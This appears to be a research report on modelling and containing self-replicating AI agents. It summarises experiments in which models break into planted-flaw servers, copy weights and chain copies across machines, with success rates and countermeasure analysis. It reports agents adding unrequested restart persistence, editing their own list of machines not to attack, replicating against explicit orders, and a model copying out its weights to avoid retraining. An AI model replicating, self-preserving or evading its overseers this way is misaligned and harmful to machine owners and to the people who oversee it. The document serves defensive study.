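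These calculations assume that every takedown reaches 80% of the remaining units. In practice, the survivors may be the units that didn't use the closed account or server, so a second takedown of the same kind would remove far fewer. Conficker also shows that defenders can take control away from an attacker without removing any units. A takedown of a replicator counts as removal only if the units need what defenders shut down.

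### Comparing the countermeasures

The outbreaks above provide evidence on the speed of patching and traffic filtering. The other speeds in this table are rough judgments:

| Countermeasure | What it changes | Likely speed | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching | Lowers the success rate q | Days to weeks | Other weaknesses |
| Monitoring | Raises the detection rate δ if someone acts on alerts | Minutes to weeks | Units that look like normal software |
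| Isolation | Lowers β by blocking paths, or raises γ by cutting off infected hosts | Minutes if automated | Paths that nobody has blocked |
| Revoking credentials | Raises γ for units using a stolen key, and lowers β by closing paths the key opened | Minutes once someone identifies the key | Units that no longer need the key |
| Checks by cloud providers | Lower β by stopping new rented units | Immediate if done before rental | Hacked machines and stolen accounts |
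| Removing hosted model files | Lowers the share of copies that finish set-up | Hours to days | Other download sites and weights already copied |

Isolation has an important advantage against an adaptive agent because a blocked path protects a host no matter how many weaknesses the host has, as long as the agent can't find another route. Guan and colleagues tested their worm on a network with no internal barriers, and they expect that even basic segmentation would substantially limit it. The sandbox results for instruction-borne spread showed that isolating a running agent's tools and files can be similarly effective.

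Revoking credentials is probably the fastest measure against agents that depend on a vendor's model, and it can remove many of them at once. It can also block further break-ins by agents that run their own weights on hacked machines, but it doesn't stop the ones already running there. Cloud providers' checks don't stop these agents either, since an agent that uses hacked machines never has to pass them.

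Removing model files from a public site works only while new copies download them from there. If 80% of new copies did, and removal stopped all of those, R would fall from 1.4 to 0.28. But existing copies could send the files to new hosts themselves, so the drop might last only until they switched to doing that.

### Slow, heavy replicators

A replicator that carries its own weights gives defenders much more time than Code Red or Slammer did. Guan and colleagues' worm took about five days to reach half of its test network. If a population doubled every three days and lost no units for other reasons, defenders would have just over four days to isolate each unit, compared with 20 minutes for Code Red. Patching took 16 days in 2001. The population would grow about 40-fold in that time, so patching could still help during the outbreak.

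Limits on the number of connections a host can make are less promising. Sellke, Shroff and Bagchi (2005) used a branching process in *Modeling and Automated Containment of Worms* to design a way to contain worms automatically in their early stages. A Code Red machine needed about 11,930 random probes to find one victim, so capping each machine's probes below that number would keep R below 1. For a replicator that succeeds in one attempt out of twenty, the cap would have to be below 20 attempts. Ordinary software routinely makes that many connections, so defenders would need some other way to recognize an attempt.

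Slow spread also attracts less attention. Slammer disrupted networks worldwide within minutes, which made it obvious. Staniford and colleagues warned in 2002 that a slower worm hidden in normal traffic could take over more than 10 million machines. Guan and colleagues' prototype left recognizable traces, including unusual network connections and the same passwords used on many machines, but it wasn't built to hide.

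Content filtering may lose its main advantage as well. It could take two hours to respond to Code Red and still contain it, because every copy sent the same code. Moore and colleagues note that if each copy of a worm looks different, filtering works no better than blacklisting. An agent that writes new commands for each target could weaken filtering in this way without any special disguise. Its weights might still provide a signature, since they are large and usually identical from copy to copy, but only where defenders can inspect the transfer.

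Cleanup also has to be more thorough. A few machines with wrong clocks were enough to restart Code Red, and Conficker survived for years on neglected machines. Conficker could do little more in 2014 than in 2009, because its creators had lost the ability to update it, but a replicator left on a forgotten server could keep reading new security advisories and try again whenever one described a weakness it could use.

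## What have replication experiments measured?

How well these defenses would work depends on how often AI agents succeed in copying themselves and how long each copy takes. Researchers first tested the steps of replication separately and later the whole process.

RepliBench is the main test of individual steps of replication. Black and colleagues built it at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models. Its 20 groups of tasks cover the four parts of replication. A model attempts each task separately, so it never has to build on its earlier work. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, a May 2026 study by the nonprofit Palisade Research, reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups.

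That score is the chance of at least one success in ten attempts. If attempts are independent, a score of 50% means that a single attempt succeeds 6.7% of the time. Suppose replication takes four tasks of this difficulty. An agent with ten tries at each would complete all four 6% of the time, but an agent with one try at each would do so about one time in 50,000. The success rate q therefore depends on which failures a real replicator could retry. It could probably retry a failed installation, but a failed login might lock the account.

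Later models do much better. According to Palisade, success on AISI's replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

### Copying to a machine the agent can already use

Some of the first tests of complete self-replication did not require agents to break into another computer. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai, led by Xudong Pan, gave agents access to an undefended second computing environment and told them to start a running copy of themselves there. The agents had to copy the model's weights and software and install whatever was missing. In the team's first study, which eWeek covered in *AI Goes Rogue?* (2025), Llama-3.1-70B succeeded in five of ten trials and Qwen2.5-72B in nine of ten, too few trials to establish which model was better.

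The team then tested 32 AI systems in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025). Eleven of them copied themselves at least once in ten attempts, including some built on models with only 14 billion parameters. Models with more than 30 billion parameters had two hours per attempt, and smaller ones had 40 minutes. Pan and colleagues contrast their findings with those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which had tested their own models on replication-related tasks and concluded that the risk was minimal.

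Eleven of the 32 systems passed at least once, but that share can't be used as the success rate of a single attempt. A system that works 5% of the time has a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts, and one that works 10% of the time has a 35% chance of failing all ten. Palisade reports a success rate of 70% for Qwen2.5-32B, one of the successful models.

These tests help estimate only the set-up part of R, the chance that a copy becomes a working unit once it has a host. The tasks are close to ordinary system administration, so the results are easy to believe but are weak evidence that an agent could spread to machines whose owners hadn't let it in.

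### Breaking in before copying

Palisade's study also tested whether an agent could break into the server it was copying a model to. In each run, an agent on one GPU server received the address of another and a single instruction to take it over and start a working copy of a model there. The target ran a web application in which the researchers had planted one easy flaw. The application also held login details for the server, which real applications rarely do. The target had no intrusion detection, no limit on repeated requests and no other defenses.

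The researchers counted a run as a success if the new copy answered requests:

| Model and release date | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% |
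| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |

The improvement in Claude models is too large to be chance. The 95% confidence interval is about 2–18% for Opus 4 and 65–90% for Opus 4.6, which came out nine months later.

Nearly all of that improvement came after the break-in, in copying the weights and getting the copy to work. Opus 4 took full control of the target in all 36 runs, but it copied the weights in only eight and got a copy working in two. Opus 4.6 took control in 35 of 36 runs and got a copy working in 29. Because Opus 4 already broke into these easy targets every time, the test could not show whether newer models had also become better at breaking in.

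The 81% applies only to the first generation of copies. Claude and GPT models can't access their own weights, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B-A10B instead, as The Decoder also notes. That model would have to do any further copying, and it succeeded in 19% of the runs it didn't refuse. A capable vendor model could therefore increase the number of first-generation copies without affecting R in later generations.

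Palisade also points out that Qwen3.6-27B, which fits on one GPU, matched GPT-5.4 at 33%, but the two had different tasks. Qwen had to copy its own, smaller set of weights, and it handed the copying to a second agent with a fresh memory. GPT-5.4 had to move about 119 GB and did everything in one session.

Counting refusals as failures would lower GPT-5.4's rate to 15% and Qwen3.5-122B-A10B's to 7%. Whether to count them depends on who releases the replicator. A vendor can keep its model's refusals in place, but anyone with an open-weight model can train them out, so the higher rate, which excludes refusals, is safer to use for Qwen.

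The main outside objection is that the targets were too easy. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, noted that the researchers had deliberately placed the vulnerabilities in them. O'Reilly also said that malware has copied itself between machines for decades, but knew of no case outside a laboratory that used a locally run language model.

Palisade's researchers acknowledge that their targets were simple and lacked defenses, but reply that the same general kinds of flaws appear regularly in real software and that their main contribution is the copying that follows a break-in. This is a reasonable defense of the results on setting up a copy, which should carry over to any similar GPU server that an agent manages to enter. It doesn't help estimate how many such servers there are. The researchers expect the main obstacle outside the laboratory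 to be finding GPU servers that an agent can both reach and break into. According to The Decoder, their public simulator assumes that agents would hack and spread as effectively in the real world as in the tests, which leaves out that obstacle.

### A worm on a mixed network

Guan and colleagues' experiment came closer to a real outbreak, because the agents had to find their own targets and many were active at once. The researchers released one agent into a network of 33 virtual machines, including Linux and Windows computers as well as simulated devices such as a printer and a camera. They ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each. The agents used an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single 80 GB GPU.

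Across the 15 runs, the agents made 954 attempts to take over a machine:

| Stage | Attempts that got this far | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Started | 954 | — |
| Identified the machine's real weakness | 785 | 82% |
| Gained full control | 346 | 44% |
| Started a new agent there | 306 | 88% |

On average, 32% of attempts produced a new agent, and the worm spread to 62% of the network. Most failures in the second stage came from faulty attack code, although the agents had usually chosen a suitable method. This suggests that models with better coding skills would raise q.

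The agents had a lot of help from their harness, the software that gives a model its tools and memory. The model kept making errors when it tried to install copies, so Guan and colleagues wrote tools that handled the routine steps. The harness also let agents share stolen passwords and avoid attacking the same machine at the same time. The 88% is thus a result for the model and its tools together. An attacker could write such tools too, so this help doesn't make the result unrealistic. A model's failure with a simpler harness, in RepliBench or elsewhere, is therefore weak evidence that the model can't replicate.

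The success rate varied widely between machines, from 15 of 15 attempts on one to 1 of 54 on another. Other agents could retry after a failure, so the worm eventually captured some machines that withstood most attempts. Agents capture the easy machines first and then spend more of their time on difficult ones, so R declines faster than one would predict from the average success rate and the number of remaining hosts.

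The number of infected machines grew roughly linearly at first and then slowed, whereas basic epidemic models predict exponential growth at the start. The loss of easy targets may explain part of this, but limited computing power may explain more, because each run could process only about ten model requests at a time, however many agents there were. The agents made about nine takeover attempts a day in each network.

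On average, a run reached 5.1 generations of copies. Dividing seven days by 5.1 gives a rough generation interval of about 33 hours. The deepest line of descent contains some of the fastest copies, which biases the estimate downward, and any time left after the last new generation appeared biases it upward.

### Computing power in the Toronto experiment

The worm's agents on weak machines rely on captured GPU machines for their reasoning. Tom Vazdar, who teaches at the Open Institute of Technology, argued in Live Science that this two-tier design was the worm's most dangerous feature, because a camera could become "a thinking node in the attack network." That overstates the camera's role, since the reasoning runs on the GPU machines.

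The main experiment only simulated the capture of computing power. Five of the 33 machines counted as GPU machines but had no GPUs attached. All the agents used a shared pool of 30 GPUs outside the test networks. Each new agent sent its requests back through its chain of parent agents to the starting machine. Every agent in these runs therefore depended on that machine, so the experiment didn't test the claim that the worm has no single point of control.

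Guan and colleagues separately tested the missing step, in which an agent sets up a local model and a new agent, using real GPUs and giving the agent full access to the machine. It succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts (69%). In the main runs, agents took control of an average of 3.7 of the five GPU machines. Together, these results suggest that an average run would have produced two to three machines able to run the model, and many others that depended on them. Retries could raise that number. It is unknown how fast the worm would spread with only this much computing power, and Guan and colleagues say their measured times may be optimistic for a worm that starts with a single GPU machine.

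Nobody removed agents during the main runs, so they provide no estimate of γ, and no outbreak could die out by chance. One run that the researchers excluded hints at what incomplete removal might do. They had accidentally included a file of administrator passwords with the worm's code, and the agents found it and spread unusually fast. After 80 hours the researchers tried to stop every agent but missed one, which still had the passwords and started a second wave.

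The main limitation, as in Palisade's study, is the artificial network. Every machine had at least one weakness, none had antivirus or active firewall software, and each could reach all the others. Guan and colleagues say this limits what they can claim about the prototype's practical maturity but doesn't undermine the threat. They are right about feasibility, but R could be far lower in a defended network.

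David Lie, a professor at the University of Toronto, told Scientific American that the work was a "wake-up call" to develop countermeasures quickly. Lie works at the same university as several of the researchers and gave them feedback on the manuscript, so this assessment isn't fully independent.

### One copy or a continuing chain

Making one working copy is easier than starting a line of copies that continues. The original agent runs on a machine that people have prepared for it. Its copy runs on whatever the agent managed to set up, and any missing file or wrong setting may stop it from making the next one. The studies differ in how much of this they tested:

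| Study | Did agents have to break in? | Did they have to set up a model? | Did copies have to make further copies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fudan's test of 32 systems | No | Yes | No |
| Palisade, most runs | Yes | Yes | No |
| Palisade, chain runs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Toronto, main runs | Yes | No | Yes |

Palisade's chain runs are the only ones in the table that combine all three. In the longest demonstration, the researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt on a server in Canada. The model broke into a server in the United States and set up a copy of itself there. That copy did the same to a server in Finland, and the copy in Finland then spread to a server in India. Each target had a different flaw. The three steps took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each on average, and the researchers stopped the experiment while the last copy was still working.

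This is good evidence that a copy can be as functional as its parent. Each copy had only one target, so it could make at most one copy of its own, and the experiment couldn't show whether a population would grow. The result also comes from a single completed chain, so it gives no success rate for the whole process.

In other runs, the researchers saved successful copies of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B and used them as starting points for the next step. Excluding refusals, the success rate was 19% at the first step, 9% at the second and 6% at the third. The later copies did worse at set-up, but they took control of their targets more often, in 94–96% of runs compared with 64% at the first step. Each step also used different targets, so the experiment can't separate the effect of generation from that of the target.

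If an agent got only one attempt at each step, these rates would give it about a 1 in 930 chance of completing all three. A real replicator could keep trying, but at the third-step rate it would need about 16 attempts on similar targets to produce one copy on average. R would therefore depend heavily on how many attempts it could make before somebody removed it.

Refusals make the chain more likely to break because every new copy has to agree to continue. Even occasional refusals remove some descendants in each generation. At the third step, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused in 327 of 421 runs, although it had never refused at the second. The researchers used many versions of the prompt, which may account for much of the difference. In a smaller set of runs, the agents launched the next step themselves instead of relying on the researchers' software. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in two of 32 of these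 runs and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in one of 16.

The Toronto runs are stronger evidence of continued spread because new agents found and attacked further machines for several generations, but those agents didn't have to bring a model with them. Zhou and Freeman's device study is limited because, as described earlier, a separate server directed the copying. Together, the experiments have shown every part of a self-sustaining outbreak, but none has yet shown a growing population of agents that supplies its own computing power.

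### Replication that nobody requested

All of the results so far concern whether agents can replicate when told to. How often an agent tries to replicate without being told to is a separate question.

In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested agents' tendency to replicate themselves. They put agents in charge of an online service running on a cluster of machines. In one of two scenarios, demand rose suddenly and the agent had to keep response times below 50 milliseconds, which it could do by starting more copies of its own service. The instructions didn't mention replication. They tested 21 models ten times in each scenario and concluded that more than half showed a pronounced tendency toward uncontrolled replication.

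The most useful measure in the study is how often an agent made more copies than the task needed:

| Model | Trials with at least one copy | Trials with more copies than needed | Copies made in ten trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% | 20 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 10% | 38 |
| o4-mini | 90% | 60% | 32 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 66 |

Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen2.5-72B would have scored the same on a test that recorded only whether agents could copy themselves. Averages can also mislead, as they do for GPT-4o. If the task needed two extra copies, as the Claude results suggest, the one trial in which GPT-4o made too many copies must have produced at least 20.

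But calling this uncontrolled self-replication overstates what happened. The agents used the cluster's standard command for adding capacity, and all the copies stayed on machines that the operator controlled and could shut down. A cautious human administrator might also add too many servers when demand rises. The test measures how freely a model uses resources it is allowed to use, which may be only loosely related to whether it would break into other people's machines.

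In a variation on the test, Zhang and colleagues told some agents not to use cluster resources, an instruction that conflicted with the task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then made no copies, and o4-mini made them in 20% of trials. Claude Sonnet 4 made them in every trial, even though it had looked like one of the safest models when judged by excess copies. An agent that replicates against an explicit order is more concerning than one that adds a few unnecessary servers, and this difference can be lost in a single risk score. These models are all old now, so the method is more useful than the rankings.

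Shanghai AI Laboratory, where Zhang and colleagues work, uses the same approach in its broader risk reports. The July 2025 edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* separates the capability to replicate from what triggers replication, and its tasks include no instruction to replicate. Version 1.5, from February 2026, covers 13 newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. It also adds the scenario mentioned earlier, in which an automated process keeps scaling down the agent's service.

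That scenario tests how an agent responds to removal. If agents replace copies as fast as defenders delete them, deletion has much less effect than the basic models assume. This behavior is hard to interpret because ordinary cluster software also replaces failed services automatically, and an agent responsible for a service might do so because that is its job. An agent that made copies its task didn't require, or put them somewhere the operator had forbidden, would be clearer evidence of a drive to survive.

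There is some evidence that models try to replicate spontaneously, but only from special circumstances. Palisade's paper cites a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. The model then copied its own weights out in 35–80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition. AISI reported no spontaneous attempts at replication in its evaluations, even as ability rose. Ordinary models in ordinary use therefore appear to have a low tendency to replicate, but that tendency can change sharply with the situation.

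An agent told to spread may also go beyond its instructions. In two of the Toronto runs, agents arranged for new copies to restart automatically if somebody stopped them, which nobody had asked for. Agents also edited their own software's list of machines not to attack. Controls outside the agents' reach kept them contained. Their behavior suggests that a replicator could lower its own removal rate without anyone designing it to. It isn't evidence that agents would adopt the goal of spreading on their own, because these agents were given that goal.

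Outside experts who spoke to Live Science about Palisade's study were more worried about criminals using AI agents than about agents escaping on their own. For R, the difference lies in how many copies try to spread. If a share w of copies try, then

R = w × (R if every copy tried).

If R were 4 when every copy tried to replicate, it would be 0.8 when only one in five did. A criminal can bring w, the share of copies that try, close to 100% by including the instruction to replicate in every copy. An agent that replicated on its own initiative might produce copies that didn't have that goal, and its line would then soon end. But if it passed on its notes and reasons along with its weights, w could be high from the second generation onward, even if first attempts were rare.

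## Which parameters can evaluation data supply, and which are missing?

Replication tests mostly measure how often an agent succeeds once researchers have put a suitable target in front of it. An outbreak also depends on how fast the agent finds such targets and how long it lasts. For an agent that breaks into machines, the earlier formula for the reproduction number can be written as:

R = targets tried per day × share of targets that are vulnerable × success rate on a vulnerable host × days a unit stays active.

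Tests measure the third factor fairly well. The other three depend on real networks and the people who run them, so most of the evidence about them comes from ordinary malware and human intruders. Halstead and Righetti (2026) collected some of this evidence in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research nonprofit.

| Parameter | Best evidence | Laboratory or field | What would measure it |
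|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt rate | About nine takeover attempts a day by all the agents on one test network | Laboratory | Logs from agents that must find their own targets on a large, realistic network |
| Success on a vulnerable host | 81% for Claude Opus 4.6, on easy targets | Laboratory | The same test on copies of real servers with normal defenses |
| Share of hosts vulnerable | Patching records, and an upper limit of 20% of computers for the WannaCry worm in 2017 | Field, older malware | Internet scans combined with companies' own inventories |
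| Set-up time | 30–60 minutes per replication on GPU servers; an estimated 28–150 hours on cheap devices | Laboratory | Timed installations on a random sample of real devices |
| Hosts able to run the model | No count, only a judgment that few internet-facing servers have suitable GPUs | Neither | Hardware inventories from cloud providers and companies |
| Contact network | File-sharing schedules that researchers designed, and settings in public code | Mostly laboratory | Records of which machines hold keys to which others, and which agents read whose messages |
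| Detection rate | A median of 10 days to detect an intrusion | Field, other intrusions | Harmless test agents placed in real companies without the security team's knowledge |
| Ordinary loss | How long older worms stayed on machines | Field, older malware | Harmless agents left running on volunteers' machines |
| Reinfection | Two internet providers' reports about Conficker, and simulated assistants that shared files | Both, but thin | Cleaned hosts followed for several months |
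| Gain from cooperation | Exploit tests with 1, 4 and 16 agents | Laboratory | Replication trials with hundreds of agents, each with the same computing budget |

The budget condition in the last row matters because larger groups in the exploit tests did less work per agent. By Crawley and Tanaka's fit, 16 agents wrote about four and a half times as much text as one agent, so each wrote about 28% as much as an agent working alone. Replicators might all work at full capacity, in which case the tests would understate how much they gain from cooperating. Even a small error in that estimate would greatly change the critical population size.

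### From a test score to a transmission rate

Claude Opus 4.6's 81% is a probability per vulnerable target, whereas a transmission rate is the number of new units per day. To convert the probability into a rate, an evaluator has to know how many vulnerable targets an agent reaches in a day.

Suppose a unit stays active for 14 days and 1% of the hosts it tries are vulnerable. If it tries one host a day, it makes 0.01 × 0.81 × 14, or about 0.113, new units over its life. It would have to try about 9 hosts a day for R to reach 1, or about 88 if only 0.1% of hosts are vulnerable.

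| Success on a vulnerable host | Targets a day for R = 1, if 1% are vulnerable | If 0.1% are vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7 | 71 |
| 81% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 9 | 88 |
| 33% (Qwen3.6-27B) | 22 | 216 |
| 19% (Qwen3.5-122B-A10B) | 38 | 376 |

Even a perfect score would lower the requirement only from 9 targets a day to 7. Sampling error in the 81% has about as small an effect, since its confidence interval of 65–90% corresponds to a requirement of 11 to 8 targets a day. But a tenfold error in the share of vulnerable hosts changes the requirement tenfold. An evaluator would therefore learn much more about R from a rough survey of real servers than from another hundred runs of the same test.

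Nine targets a day looks feasible for one agent. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* reports 30 to 60 minutes per replication, so an agent that worked without a break could fit in 24 to 48 a day. Trying 88 targets a day would leave about 16 minutes for each. But nearly all of those targets would have no usable weakness, so the feasible number depends on how long an agent takes to give up on such a host. The tests didn't measure this, because every target had a planted flaw.

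An agent could also save time by running ordinary scanning software first and trying only the hosts that looked promising. If half of those were vulnerable, R would reach 1 with about one attempt every six days. The attempt rate and the vulnerable share must therefore describe the same set of targets. Combining a selective agent's attempt rate with the vulnerable share of the whole internet would give an R that is far too low.

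It may be easier to measure the two together, as the number of vulnerable hosts an agent finds per day. With 81% success and a 14-day lifetime, R reaches 1 if an agent finds one vulnerable host every 11 days. That threshold is low, but the host must also be able to run the model. If only one vulnerable host in 50 could do so, and the agent couldn't tell which in advance, the required 9 targets a day would rise to about 440.

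The 14-day life is also uncertain. Palisade's researchers cite a median detection time of 10 days from a 2024 report by the security company Mandiant. If defenders detect units at a constant rate, a median of 10 days implies a mean of about 14, so detection alone could account for the 14-day life. If ordinary losses alone would also end units after 14 days on average, then units facing both would last only about 7 days on average, and R = 1 would require 17 targets a day.

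Averages can also hide a link between the factors. Neglected hosts are probably easier to break into and slower to be cleaned. Suppose half of all hosts are neglected, and that 1.8% of these are vulnerable and units last 25 days on them. In the other half, 0.2% are vulnerable and units last 3 days. The averages are still 1% and 14 days, but most new units start on neglected hosts, where they last longer, so R reaches 1 at about 5 targets a day instead of 9. To notice this, an evaluator would need to measure vulnerability and detection time on the same hosts.

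### Growth alone does not reveal R

If a replicator did start to spread, defenders would probably learn its growth rate first. As the earlier examples with a three-day doubling time showed, they would also need the removal rate to work out R:

R = 1 + growth rate/removal rate.

A population that doubles every seven days grows at about 0.099 per day. The same growth fits all of these cases:

| Units removed per day | Average life | R | Share of hosts to protect |
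|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50 days | 6.0 | 83% |
| 5% | 20 days | 3.0 | 66% |
| 20% | 5 days | 1.5 | 33% |

A fairly small study of lifetimes would separate these cases. If defenders identified some active units and checked them a week later, about 87% would still be active with 2% daily removal, but only 25% with 20% removal. Ten units would usually be enough to distinguish the two rates. Defenders would have to leave those units running for the week. They might prefer to move the units to an isolated network, but the study would then no longer measure how quickly real owners remove them.

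Epidemiologists often estimate R from the growth rate and the generation interval instead. This works well when the interval is short. In the model with constant rates, the average interval equals the average life of a unit. With a seven-day doubling time and an average interval of 5 days, that model gives an R of 1.5, while assuming that all copies appear exactly at the average interval gives 1.6. With an average interval of 50 days, the two estimates are 6 and 141. For slow replicators, defenders therefore need to know how the intervals vary as well as their average. Laboratory intervals are a poor substitute, because agents in those tests spent little or no time looking for vulnerable hosts.

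The estimated growth rate may be wrong if the share of active units that defenders detect is changing. If they detect a constant 5%, their count is one-twentieth of the true number but grows at the right rate. If the share rises from 5% to 10% in a week, the count doubles even if the population hasn't grown.

### Substitutes for the missing data

#### Internet scans

Researchers can estimate the share of vulnerable hosts by scanning large numbers of internet addresses and recording which software versions they run. These scans work best for a known flaw in an internet-facing service. They miss machines behind firewalls, which an agent might reach from inside a company, and they can't reveal stored passwords. A scan might find some servers that already run AI models, but it would miss idle GPUs.

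A good estimate of the vulnerable share isn't enough to predict the size of an outbreak. Halstead and Righetti estimate that up to 400 million computers, or 20% of the world's total, ran versions of Windows that WannaCry could infect if unpatched. The worm infected about 230,000, roughly one in 1,700 of them, partly because a kill switch in its code stopped it after seven hours.

The vulnerable share can also fall quickly. After attacks on Microsoft's Exchange email servers in 2021, owners patched 80% of servers within 10 days of the patch's release and more than 92% within 23 days. Halstead and Righetti think this was faster than usual because attackers were already using the flaws. For widely used software in general, they find it plausible that owners install 90% of patches within two weeks to three months, though they found little recent data.

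An adaptive agent can move on to newer flaws, so the relevant parameter is the share of hosts with any usable flaw open at a given moment. The average number of open flaws per host is the rate at which new ones appear multiplied by how long each stays open. Suppose each host gains one usable flaw a year on average, at random times. About 26% of hosts are vulnerable at any moment if flaws stay open for 112 days, and about 10% if they stay open for 37 days. Those durations are the median times to fix serious flaws found in security tests in 2017 and 2025, according to a figure that Halstead and Righetti cite. Patching data can therefore help estimate the share of vulnerable hosts, but the number of new flaws an agent can use still has to be measured.

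#### Decoy machines

A decoy, or honeypot, is a machine that defenders set up to attract and record attacks. Decoys show which weaknesses attackers try and how often, but they measure total attempts, not attempts per unit.

Suppose defenders place 1,000 decoys among 10 million similar addresses and record 50 attempts a day on the decoys. If agents choose targets at random, they make about 500,000 total attempts a day. That could mean 50,000 units trying 10 targets each or 5,000 units trying 100 each. Defenders would have to tell the units apart to know which, which is difficult if units route their traffic through one another. Agents that recognized and avoided decoys would also make the estimated total too low.

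#### Lifetimes of earlier infections

Botnets, networks of infected machines controlled by an attacker, provide years of data on how long owners leave infections in place. The Conficker botnet's long decline is useful evidence about neglected machines. But a large language model puts a much heavier load on a machine than Conficker did, so the owner is more likely to notice it.

Cryptojacking, in which attackers use other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency, is probably a closer comparison because it also takes a lot of computing power and can run up the victim's bill. Crawley and Tanaka mention it as a precedent for agents that take over hardware to run more agents. Records of how long mining software survives on GPU servers would be a better guide to a replicator's lifetime than records from office computers or cameras.

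The estimate of R also depends on how researchers sample infections. Suppose 90% of infections last 2 days and 10% last 120 days, for an average of 13.8 days. On any given day, 87% of active infections are long-lasting ones. A researcher who examined only the infections active that day would greatly overestimate the average duration, and therefore R. Researchers can avoid this by following infections from the day they start.

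For spread through instructions, usage data can partly substitute for evaluation data. *AgentWorm* uses a count of 40,000 active OpenClaw agents, which is an upper limit on the size of an outbreak among them, but estimating R would require data on how often they contact one another.

#### Incident records

Security companies' records are the best available source on detection, but a median is the wrong statistic because R depends on the mean. If a tenth of intrusions went unnoticed for a year, the mean would be at least 36 days even if the median were still 10 days. The records also omit undiscovered intrusions, which probably include some of the longest.

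Known outbreaks are also unrepresentative because they are the ones that didn't die out. In the earlier example, R is 1.4 and units last 14 days. Two months after the release of a single unit, only about a third of lines would still have active units, with an average of 17 each. An analyst who saw a line of that size and assumed that it had grown at the average rate would estimate R at almost 1.7. Defenders would do better to record failed outbreaks too, including worms that infected two or three machines and then stopped.

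Even the date of detection can be unclear. In the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, about eight weeks passed between the agents' first unsanctioned activity and the outage that prompted OpenAI to step in, according to the dates in Willison (2026), *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. However, Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reported that OpenAI had missed several earlier warning signs. An epidemic model uses the date when defenders remove a unit, so incident reports should give that date separately from the date of the first alert.

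### GovAI's expert study

Halstead and Righetti used expert judgment to estimate the economic damage from worms that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data. They estimate that two such worms from 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, caused about $1 billion and $10 billion in damage, respectively. Both worms relied on what Halstead and Righetti call an "elite exploit," which works against more than 10 million systems, needs no action by the victim and gives the attacker extensive control. They consider the need for such an exploit the main obstacle to releasing a worm of this kind, and they wanted to know how much the risk would rise if AI removed that obstacle.

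They ran a small survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. Of 33 people invited, 8 cybersecurity experts and 13 superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) took part in the first round, in July and August 2025. The second round, in December 2025 and January 2026, had 13 superforecasters but only 4 experts. The experts were people who were easy to recruit, and some had already commented on drafts of the report. Participants received an average of about $700 and a 16-page background paper that left out the authors' own estimates.

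The survey compared two scenarios. In the baseline, AI didn't improve further. In the other, a freely downloadable model with no safeguards enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers, each working alone for three months, to develop an elite exploit.

Halstead and Righetti estimated the risk in two ways, one of which was a risk model that divided potential attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the most capable states. For each class, they multiplied the chance that its members could launch such a worm by the chance that at least one would want to. They combined the classes into the chance of at least one attack in a year and multiplied that by their own estimate of the likely damage. In this model, the AI scenario added roughly $1–10 billion a year in expected damage from the first major attack.

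They also asked participants about the overall risk directly:

| Estimate for 2026 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage, baseline | about 12% | about 5% |
| The same, with AI help | 41% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all such worms, baseline | $15 billion | $10 billion |
| The same, with AI help | $67 billion | $33 billion |

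Both groups thought AI help would multiply the risk by roughly three to five. The baseline is less certain. Halstead and Righetti converted the baseline chances in the first row into expected damage and got $2.4 billion for experts and about $1 billion for superforecasters. The experts' direct estimate was six times as high and the superforecasters' was ten times as high, although these covered all attacks instead of only the first. The choice of question therefore changed the result more than the AI scenario did. Halstead and Righetti find the higher baselines implausible because the record since 2009 suggests about $1 billion a year.

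They report broad agreement on the order of magnitude of the risk but much less on who would cause it. Multiplying each group's median answers for ability and willingness gives these rough chances of an attack within a year, without further AI progress:

| Type of attacker | Authors | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams of 10 experienced hackers | 0.08% | 0.03% | 11% |
| State teams of 100 | 1.3% | 8.5% | 12% |
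| State teams of 1,000 | 2.9% | 32% | 4.7% |

For small criminal teams, the superforecasters' figure is several hundred times the experts', so groups with similar totals can have very different ideas about where to direct defenses. The median participant in each group thought that keeping the model behind safeguards, or giving selected defenders a four-month head start, would lower the risk. Participants disagreed about how much, and several doubted that four months would be long enough.

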